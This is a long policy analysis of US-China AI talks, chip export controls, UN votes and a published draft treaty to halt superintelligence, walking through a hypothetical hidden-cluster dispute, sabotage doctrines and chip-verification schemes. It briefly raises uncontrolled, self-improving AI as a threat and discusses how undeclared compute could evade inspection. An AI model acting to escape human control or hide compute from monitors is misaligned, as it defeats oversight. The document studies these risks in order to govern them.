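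TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also left open how much human involvement is enough. They could disagree, for example, about whether a commander may approve a whole campaign and leave the individual strikes to software. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover many more operations, but only if China accepts Bessent's description of it.

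This is weak evidence about how governments would treat an agreement with inspectors and penalties. A dialogue gives the other side almost no new power to do harm, so even a government that expected the worst of its partner could safely take part. In the September agreement, the two governments went from a first discussion to an announced channel in about a week. That speed suggests that neither thought it had much to lose, and it fits Fearon's theory that states bargain hardest over deals that will bind them.

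The arrangements count against the strongest version of the spillover claim, that disputes over enforcing other agreements stop governments cooperating on AI. China has not refused to deal with the United States on AI, whatever its view of the Iran sanctions.

### Chips and copied models

American controls on AI chips are a harder test because they concern AI and hurt China directly. The new rules of 16 November restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they can rent computing power without buying the hardware. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which is in the company's second tier of chips.

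The dispute over Iran might have stayed out of the AI talks because different officials handle it. That explanation doesn't work for the dispute over chips, because Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue for the United States, also runs the Treasury. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule restricting China's computing power, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but the presidents still met three days later.

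On the day of the new rule, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether a US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the summit. Spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI, China News Service reported. About the summit, she said only that the two sides were in contact.

The other close dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing products. Chinese officials defended it in July talks as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report of November 2026. He Lifeng and Bessent held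 their first AI discussion less than two weeks after the September accusation.

Neither dispute concerns the enforcement of an agreement between the two countries. The chip controls enforce American law, and the distillation charges largely concern companies' terms of use. China can call the controls unfair, but it can't say the United States has exceeded powers China gave it. Nothing here is equivalent to the sense of betrayal Russia expressed over Libya after letting a resolution pass.

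The chip controls may still make a later agreement harder to enforce. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If a future AI agreement punished violations by cutting off foreign chips, the threat would be less effective against a country that had already stopped relying on them. China could then be as willing to sign as before, but the other parties would have lost one of their better means of enforcement.

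Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. That could work for a dialogue, but an agreement to limit large-scale AI development would probably require counting or monitoring chips, so its negotiators could hardly leave chips to separate meetings.

China's relations with the Netherlands follow a similar pattern. American restrictions prevent the Dutch company ASML from selling its newest chipmaking machines to China, and in September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. On 25 November 2026 the two foreign ministers nevertheless supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI, according to 世界新聞網's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. China had also just agreed to set up an AI dialogue with Australia, 聯合新聞網 reported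 in *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. These commitments are as limited as those between Beijing and Washington.

### Votes and talks at the United Nations

The United States has been more willing to discuss AI with China than with all countries at once. On 6 November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on two resolutions about military AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The first encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks, and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026. It passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, but China did not.

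The second resolution, on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of those weapons. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed this one too.

The United States agreed with China on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 and, by Bessent's account, agreed to something broader in 2026. In between, it voted against a UN resolution on much the same principle. The Trump administration most likely objected to the forum. It said the first resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology." A vote against a UN text is therefore a poor guide to what Washington will accept elsewhere.

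The Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, five days after voting down continued sanctions relief for Iran. The United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Russia said the Council would duplicate work in other forums, and China called for accountability and a grounding in international law. The three countries would probably have made much the same arguments without the Iran dispute, one of the Council's worst over enforcement in years.

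Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. Once activated, these weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A group of government experts has discussed them in Geneva since 2017 and decides by consensus. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the disagreements. In 2025 the United States, Russia, China and Israel insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, while most states feared that this would exclude weapons that injure people or damage property. The United States also denied that existing law requires human control and judgment as such.

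Governments in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat reported that month. Experts have two years to write a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Both let the work go ahead once the Geneva decision left that question open.

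This could be spillover in the form of narrower terms. But some of the states with the clearest record of objecting to past enforcement are ready to negotiate. Brazil, which proposed limits on the use of force after the intervention in Libya, delivered a statement in September 2025 on behalf of 42 states that were ready to negotiate a new instrument. Pakistan, which opposed the return of sanctions on Iran later that month, was one of the 42. India was more cautious and had reservations about the proposed wording on human control. So a government can resent how others enforced one set of rules and still ask for new ones, at least while nobody has proposed who would enforce them.

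### What each government gives as its reason

None of the three governments seems to have publicly tied its position on AI to an earlier enforcement dispute. The closest they have come is the warning to international courts in their leaders' Shenzhen declaration. This is relevant because governments that insist on consent before a court may act would probably want AI inspectors to need their consent too.

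**The United States** gives its reasons most openly. In September Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. In November, according to VOA, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The change of president explains this position better than any enforcement dispute does. The United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024, under Biden, and against it in 2025, under Trump. The objection to centralised control does sound like a fear that an enforcer would overreach, but Washington supported enforcement in the most prominent dispute of 2025, over the Iran sanctions.

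China has more reason to complain about enforcement, yet in July 2025 it proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. After the September summit, its foreign ministry also asked for a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If complaints about enforcement had shaped China's AI policy, it should have been wary of such bodies, so its support is evidence against spillover. The evidence is weak because China would have a lot of influence over an organisation based in Shanghai and has a veto in the Security Council. Supporting governance in general also commits China to less than accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres would.

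**Russia** is the most likely of the three to carry a grievance over enforcement into AI, because it has often cited Libya and the Iran sanctions in other debates. It is not part of the dialogue between Washington and Beijing, so its record on AI consists mostly of votes and statements at the UN. The Stimson Center describes Russia's objection to a Security Council role in AI as long-standing, so the return of the Iran sanctions in 2025 is unlikely to have caused it. Russia prefers other forums, but this preference is less convincing because it has resisted binding rules in one of them, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. It also has a direct interest in avoiding such rules, because it is fighting a war in which both sides rely heavily on drones.

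### Expecting China to cheat

Some American opponents of an AI agreement complain that past agreements were enforced too little. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They say China has cheated on trade agreements, taking the benefits and using its power to stop other countries from enforcing the obligations. They also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about and did nothing to stop.

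Second, they argue that China is behind in AI models and chips, so a limit on everyone would help it catch up. They also think verification would be nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector couldn't tell the difference by counting equipment. They recommend that the United States and its allies deny China what it needs to build advanced AI, including chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and trained people.

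This argument, that enforcement will be too weak, is the accuser's reason for refusing. But even for Dodge and Hochberg, expected cheating may not be the deciding reason. Their second argument is that the United States would be giving up a lead, which would still be a reason to refuse if China complied perfectly.

Their historical evidence is selective. They say that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons concerned, but inspections under the INF Treaty and START let it learn more. The Soviet Union did cheat by building the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it later agreed to dismantle it. The failure to enforce Versailles supports better enforcement as much as it supports having no treaty.

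Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification is stronger, because software is much harder to inspect than a missile. Baker and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to use chips that could block forbidden work. Inspectors would not have to guess what a model was doing, but every party would have to trust the chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking hardware. They want controls on chips that are already abroad, and they concede that some chips get past the present controls. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. If the United States could track chips well enough to keep them from China, it would have solved part of the verification problem for a treaty, but not the part that requires access to data centres inside China.

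Bessent agrees that American companies must keep their lead, but says that competition has nothing to do with a rule that a human must be involved in major military operations. He is right that some rules disadvantage the leading country very little, but this doesn't apply to a limit on how capable a model may be, which would disadvantage the leader the most.

### The lead, profit or verification?

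The United States, which leads in AI, broadly resists limits, while China, its closest rival, broadly welcomes them. This fits the theory that countries are reluctant to accept limits because they want to keep a lead, which is the reason Trump gives. If grievances over enforcement explained the reluctance, China would be reluctant and the United States keen. Russia is an exception because it has no lead to protect, but its war gives it another motive.

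Commercial interest matters too. Klare connects the American votes with technology companies' warnings that even mild international controls would threaten their work. But a government that cared mainly about its companies' profits would let Nvidia sell its best chips to China, and Trump does not. The wish to stay ahead explains both the opposition to global rules and the export limits, whereas profit explains only the opposition. The H200 licences suggest a compromise between profit and staying ahead.

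The difficulty of verifying compliance explains little of what has happened so far. The resolution that the United States rejected in 2025 asked for discussions and a three-day meeting, neither of which would need inspectors. Verification problems could still block a binding limit on AI later, as they did for underground nuclear tests in 1963. But Washington and Moscow had by then got as far as arguing over the number of inspections, while neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed a number for AI.

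## How could enforcement of an AI agreement be disputed?

One published draft of an AI agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, want governments to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, because they fear it would kill everyone.

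No government has taken up the draft, and its authors say the political will for it does not exist. But it specifies who may accuse, who decides and who may use force, so we can trace clause by clause how a dispute would unfold.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A government must also declare, and let inspectors monitor, any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

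### Why AI invites disputes

The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or forecast the weather. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear technology, where weapons have an obviously dangerous purpose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Armed forces use these chips too and may not want inspectors near them, so the draft permits less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. The draft acknowledges that some states may find this unfair. Those sites would also be an obvious place for a government to hide a project.

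The evidence will often be secret. The draft relies heavily on intelligence gathered by each state, but it requires its technical body to pass everything the body receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. An American agency that gave the body an informant's report about a Chinese laboratory would therefore be giving it to China. The draft promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, but an agency might still reasonably withhold the report. The accused state could then say, as Russia did about its cruise missile, that it does not know what it is supposed to correct.

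Thresholds also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²². Sixteen H100s could do that much computing in nine days, and nobody has to declare a cluster that small. The draft bans research on such algorithms for this reason, though Scher concedes that verifying the ban "looks pretty hard".

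The head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it. A cluster could therefore be legal in March, illegal in April and legal again in May. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raised the related concern that the more precisely a government defines a threshold, the less closely it tracks the danger. One called such red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

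A state may also believe it has only days to act. Many of these fears concern the point when AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors without human help. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has argued that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that it would take months or years according to most projections. A government that agrees with Abecassis can't wait for inspectors, and if it bombs a data centre, nobody will find out how long the process would have taken.

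### The hidden cluster

The draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with only the United States and China as initial members. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's actions.

Suppose one of these two powers learns that its rival has 2,000 H100s in an undeclared building beside a naval base. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. Under their assumptions about H100 speed, 2,000 could reach the banned threshold in just under six days, and the rival has five days to explain itself.

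| Day | What happens | What the two sides dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The accuser notifies the rival, the Council and the head of the technical body | Nothing yet |
| 1 | The rival acknowledges the complaint, within the 36 hours allowed | Nothing yet |
| 5 | The rival says the chips run weather models for its navy | Facts: what the chips do |
| 6 | The accuser requests a challenge inspection and the rival withholds consent | Facts: whether the evidence justifies a search |
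| 8 | The accuser destroys the building with missiles | Authority: who may decide on force |
| 9 | The accuser publishes its reasons and the rival imposes sanctions | Scope: whether the strike went too far |
| 40 | The Council reviews the strike and the accuser blocks any finding of misuse | Authority and scope, both still unsettled |

*An invented case. The notice periods come from the draft, and the other dates are assumptions.*

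The rival has broken the agreement even if it is telling the truth, because it had to declare the cluster whatever the chips were doing. But the draft allows force only against work aimed at superintelligence, so the cluster's purpose matters. Under one of the draft's definitions, other states "shall" assume that a state is aiming at superintelligence if it develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the training limits. Read literally, this could cover a large AI weather model, although the draft elsewhere encourages climate modelling. It would not cover a conventional weather simulation, which involves no training, but the two would be hard to tell apart from satellite measurements of the building's heat.

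An inspection could settle the question, but the rival could block it, because the Council can order one only by consensus and the rival is half of the Council. If the rival did consent, it would have to open the site within 24 hours. It could still object to individual inspectors, since both sides must approve the team.

On day 8, the two sides start to argue about who has authority. The rival says only the Council can find a violation, and cites Article XI, which lets the Council recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes. The accuser cites Article XII, which lets any party take such action on "credible evidence" and does not mention a prior vote. Britain and Russia argued in much the same way about the steps required before snapback.

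The drafters' commentary favours the accusing state. The drafters hope the deadlines are short enough that states will wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

Other governments could make a credible case that the strike was illegal, even if the accuser had followed the draft exactly. The draft bases protective actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and says that this may require acting first. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and keeping chips in a building is not an armed attack. Under Article 103, Charter obligations also override those in other treaties.

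The dispute over scope is about whether the accuser exceeded its authority, if it had any. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. States should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The accuser says that 2,000 chips and a six-day training run made this such a situation. The rival replies that a cyberattack on the cooling system would have stopped the chips without killing anyone. If the missiles also cut off power to a nearby town, both sides can quote the draft's instruction to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

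Parties can still dispute enforcement despite the ban on reprisals. They promise not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocations or answer them with sanctions. But the rival does not think the strike was measured, so it considers its own sanctions lawful, while the accuser considers them a fresh violation. The ban therefore restrains only governments that accept the strike, and they had little reason to retaliate anyway. It could even escalate a mild protest by a third power, which would have to declare the strike an abuse to impose sanctions on the accuser without breaking the agreement.

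### Who can block what

On day 40 the accuser helps judge its own conduct. Under the draft, the Council must review every protective action and can respond to misuse by requiring more monitoring, taking away chips or calling for sanctions. But the rules don't exclude members from decisions in which they have an interest. Each of the two powers can therefore block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it broke the rules or misused force, but neither can block an attack on itself.

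This combination is worse in one respect than the Security Council's, because the draft already provides a mandate. Over Iraq in 2003, Western governments had to look for one in old texts, and most of the Council's members could say that there wasn't one. Under the draft, deadlock removes every step between the accusation and the strike, and an accused power that refuses an inspection gives the accuser its best argument for acting alone.

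Smaller states have even less protection. The two powers can together order an inspection of a smaller state's sites or find it in violation, and it has no vote. Article XII gives every party the right to take protective action, so a smaller state could in theory do so, but it could not veto the review afterwards. The two powers could together condemn its action, while either of them could block condemnation of its own strike.

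*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this deadlock between two members. Its Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and approves challenge inspections by majority vote, so the rival could have been outvoted on day 6. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council because it reflects who leads in AI and can respond faster, since fewer governments must agree. It would be faster at changing a technical limit, but not at resolving accusations between its two members, which are the disputes that would matter most.

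### No safe way out

A government that felt wronged by the strike might want to leave, as the United States left the INF Treaty. The draft allows it to leave after 12 months' notice. In that time it must hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or destroy them under supervision. After it leaves, others may still take protective actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they found no close precedent for these conditions on withdrawal. They cite North Korea, which the Security Council sanctioned after it had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that case involved a new Council decision rather than a power that the treaty's remaining members had reserved.

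The drafters have a good reason for this, because a state that could leave with its chips might join, build up an industry and then race ahead. But governments also withdraw from agreements in protest, and here a state would have to give up its chips first. Fearon's theory suggests that governments would anticipate this and, if they can never safely leave, would bargain hardest over the clauses that could hurt them, most obviously Article XII.

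Staying out would not help much either, because protective actions can also target states that never joined, and non-members would find it hard to buy AI chips. In the earlier worked example, a distrustful state could still gain by joining if the enforcer might attack it anyway. The draft relies on a similar incentive, so disputed enforcement might not reduce its membership much. It could instead lead to members that signed under pressure and then gave inspectors as little help as possible.

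### Why write force into the text?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that arms control agreements usually don't mention force. They include it in theirs because they think the agreement cannot work without deterrence, and deterrence works better if everyone knows what a violator can expect. Some leaders may still see superintelligence as a prize after others have come to see it as a threat to everybody, and diplomacy alone might not stop them. They also argue that states would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it. Including force in the treaty at least allows it to set conditions, such as the ban on annexing territory or overthrowing governments and the requirement to state publicly when the operation will end.

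Those conditions address some real complaints. For example, NATO could not have relied on this text to remove Gaddafi. But one way an operation can end is for the state carrying it out to decide that the threat has passed. The limits are therefore only useful if they are applied well, and the two leading powers would largely apply them to themselves.

The precedents for protective actions are also disputed. The drafters cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Russia and China condemned both. The drafters say precedents show only that something can be done, not that it works. But these two also show that states can act without any agreement that the action is lawful, which is the problem a treaty is meant to solve.

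Another objection is that the threat may not be believable where it is most needed. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, above all if its AI were visibly improving itself. The hidden cluster is much less alarming, since a training run at the draft's limit would use less computing than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model already in public use in 2025. The accuser might well decide not to fire. It would probably be bolder against a country without nuclear weapons, and other states could then fairly complain that the rules bind only weak countries.

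### Deterrence without a treaty

Some writers would start with a threat and leave an agreement until later. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the AI or lost control of it. Knowing this, each side holds back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers.

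Their proposal has several levels of escalation. A state first spies on the rival's project, then secretly degrades its training runs, then openly attacks its cooling or power systems. Missile strikes on data centres come later, and wider hostilities last. To control escalation, they want governments to explain the sequence to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They dismiss a voluntary halt, arguing that without the threat of force "treaties will be reneged".

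Sabotage of this kind does not enforce any agreement, so nobody can say that the saboteur exceeded a mandate. The victim can still say that the sabotage was illegal, and has a simpler case than under the draft because it never consented to anything. The difference would narrow if mutual threats led to verified agreements, as Hendrycks and his co-authors hope, because the same threats would then enforce those agreements.

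An AI agreement would raise a dispute similar to the one over weather models. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers), Arnold (2025) imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and attacks what turns out to be a national cloud-computing project. He argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much, and cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025. Spying to measure a rival's progress also looks a lot like spying to steal its work. If each side fears that the other will strike on bad evidence, both have a reason to strike first.

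Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without their proposal, which at least adds transparency and warnings. This is a fair point, but publicly promising to sabotage dangerous projects may make it harder for a government to ignore a doubtful report.

Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on. They also call the threats "unilateral and coercive". Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart, and whether a victim could reliably identify its attacker and retaliate.

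Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since a state disrupts the AI project itself and does not need to punish anyone afterwards. This is a good answer about deterrence, but it doesn't address what happens after the disruption. A victim that can't identify its attacker may blame the wrong country, which could damage an agreement with that country.

Supporters of sabotage reply to the charge of coercion by arguing that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect norms to shift until governments can easily justify it. They also defend vague red lines, noting that laws often use words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. But courts decide what is reasonable, and people mostly accept their rulings. No court would decide whether a data centre had crossed a red line, and the Libya mandate had the same problem.

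Their comparison of MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme also raises a difficulty, because the strikes of June 2025 left inspectors knowing less about that programme than before. Sabotage that leaves the attacker less able to see the programme is a bad foundation for a system in which each side must see what the other is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists good visibility as a condition of stability, along with a capacity for sabotage on both sides.

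Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that better security could make covert sabotage impossible and leave only missile strikes. That would make a public dispute much more likely, because a victim could choose to overlook covert sabotage but not a missile strike.

Some researchers at RAND, an American think tank, would rather reduce the need to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, inspired by developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. A state that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb a building because of a doubtful report. This would not satisfy Scher and colleagues,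 because they most fear an AI that no government controls, and the ability to withstand a rival offers little protection against that.

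## Which institutional designs limit the damage?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if the Council deadlocks, the accuser is free to strike. Governments have already tried most of the alternative rules in agreements on missiles, chemical weapons or trade, but nobody has tried them on AI. The evidence therefore comes from those fields and from engineers' proposals for equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet.

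### Inspectors who report and do not punish

If the same officials find violations and choose penalties, the accused can present every inspection as the first step of an attack. The usual remedy is to separate the two jobs, as the IAEA does. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), a study of five security arrangements and their lessons for AI, describes the IAEA's board of 35 governments, which decides whether to refer a case to the Security Council. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, so the leading powers can influence the board's decisions but can't veto them.

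An AI inspectorate of this kind might report that a building holds 2,000 undeclared chips and leave governments to decide how to respond. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the inspectorate's founders would have to settle what the inspectors certify, what triggers closer scrutiny, and how the response escalates. They would also have to let the inspectorate publish without permission. In Scher and colleagues' draft, either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so one member might be able to block an embarrassing finding.

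The separation may help keep objectors inside the institution. Russia and China voted in September 2026 against referring Iran to the Security Council, but both stayed in the IAEA. However, both have their own reasons to want nuclear inspections, so this is modest evidence.

The drawback is that a finding may come late and lead to no action. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations. It also warns that uneven enforcement makes inspectors look less neutral, so they can lose trust because of how others act on their reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that an AI agency on the same model would depend on states' consent and could not enforce anything by itself.

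Russia fought the OPCW's power to name culprits even though naming them carried no penalty. The founders of an AI inspection body should therefore decide at the start whether its inspectors may assign blame. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations, which would make blame easier to assign. A cloud company or host government is likely to notice a violation on its own machines or territory before foreign inspectors do. Suspicion then falls on the user if the company or government reports the violation, and on the company or government itself if it stays silent.

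### Private talks before public accusations

A government finds it harder to correct a violation after a public accusation, because the correction looks like a confession. The Standing Consultative Commission let American and Soviet officials discuss suspicions confidentially, and START set up a similar body. Either government could call a special session, and both had to agree to any outcome. Wasil and colleagues report that the two sides resolved their START disputes through that body and other diplomatic channels.

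For AI, Baker and colleagues describe increasingly burdensome steps that inspectors could take when evidence is ambiguous. Inspectors first ask for an explanation. If that doesn't satisfy them, they concentrate on the suspect site, for example by interviewing more employees or sampling more chips. They may then ask for access they would not normally have, such as permission for people to read code that only automated tests had examined. In an extreme case, they can demand that the owner switch off the suspect computers during the investigation. Governments could also impose part of a penalty when the evidence is partial, to deter a state from splitting one serious violation into several ambiguous ones.

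A violator can benefit from drawing out talks. In January 2023 the United States complained that Russia had not met in New START's commission since October 2021. A deadline after which the accuser may go public would help. Switching off the disputed computers during talks would help more, because it removes the benefit of delay, but a state that denies having a cluster can hardly agree to switch it off. A shutdown would also be expensive for an innocent owner, so a rival could demand one in bad faith.

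### Evidence that both rivals can check

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which was legal but looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they used a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Trained experts on either side could check such a measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test for detecting a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but have not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

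An AI agreement could instead regulate something easier to measure than harm, such as the amount of computing used in a training run. The difficulty is measuring it without exposing a company's models or a government's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which released the report, says an ideal scheme would demonstrate compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

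Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, anyone with a large number of AI chips declares what they own and what they run. Inspectors then check that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no other large clusters. The scheme has six layers, each of which could in principle complete all four checks by itself.

| Layer | How it works | How much it reveals | Main weakness |
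|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Chips sign a record of the work they ran | Potentially everything a chip did, though a test can return only pass or fail | Security features have a poor record, and a rival may have made the chip |
| Network taps | Devices log a sample of the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
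| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Roughly how much computing took place, and whether the declared results are reproducible | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations confidentially | What those employees know, within an agreed scope | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
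| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Inconsistencies, and possibly unrelated secrets | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Whatever the spies find, without agreed limits | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

Two of these layers work from outside the chip, so governments could add them to existing hardware. They could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews even sooner. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, so inspectors would have many people to interview about a violation on that scale. But as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will be able to reveal a violation.

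Inspectors could test an accused state's model without stealing it if the two sides shared control of a small computing centre. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, while the accused state would control the exits and communications, so that only an agreed amount of information could leave. The smallest useful amount is a single answer, compliant or not. In *Part III* of a series on security devices for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest another way to share control. Each rival bloc would build a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. A third country could trust the device as long as it did not expect the blocs to conspire.

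Both sides would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors who examined one device in every thousand would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

These methods could settle some factual disputes, but most are years from use. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for immature technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to give foreign inspectors more access than one signed after years of engineering, but secrecy is one of the main reasons governments refuse inspections.

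Hidden chips are harder to deal with than secretive owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that they concentrate on chips already under supervision. Finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as the computer needed for a violation gets smaller. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner but had located the buildings that house only 15 percent, though it looked only for large sites.

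Koopmanschap and Barten would therefore track every new chip from the factory. This is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the memory that AI chips need. If tracking worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the agreement.

### Who may start an inspection or a penalty?

Inspectors cannot settle whether a penalty is lawful. The snapback dispute lasted partly because nobody was responsible for ruling on whether the Europeans had triggered the mechanism properly. An AI agreement should say who may complain, what steps they must try first, what happens if the accused won't take part, and who decides whether the accuser completed those steps.

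The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it hard for an accused country to block an inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accuser and the accused can't take part in that vote. The Council can later consider whether the accuser abused the procedure and whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. The 1996 test ban treaty instead requires 30 votes from a 51-member council to approve an inspection. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons treaty but required consensus in the Council, which removes the safeguard against the accused blocking them.

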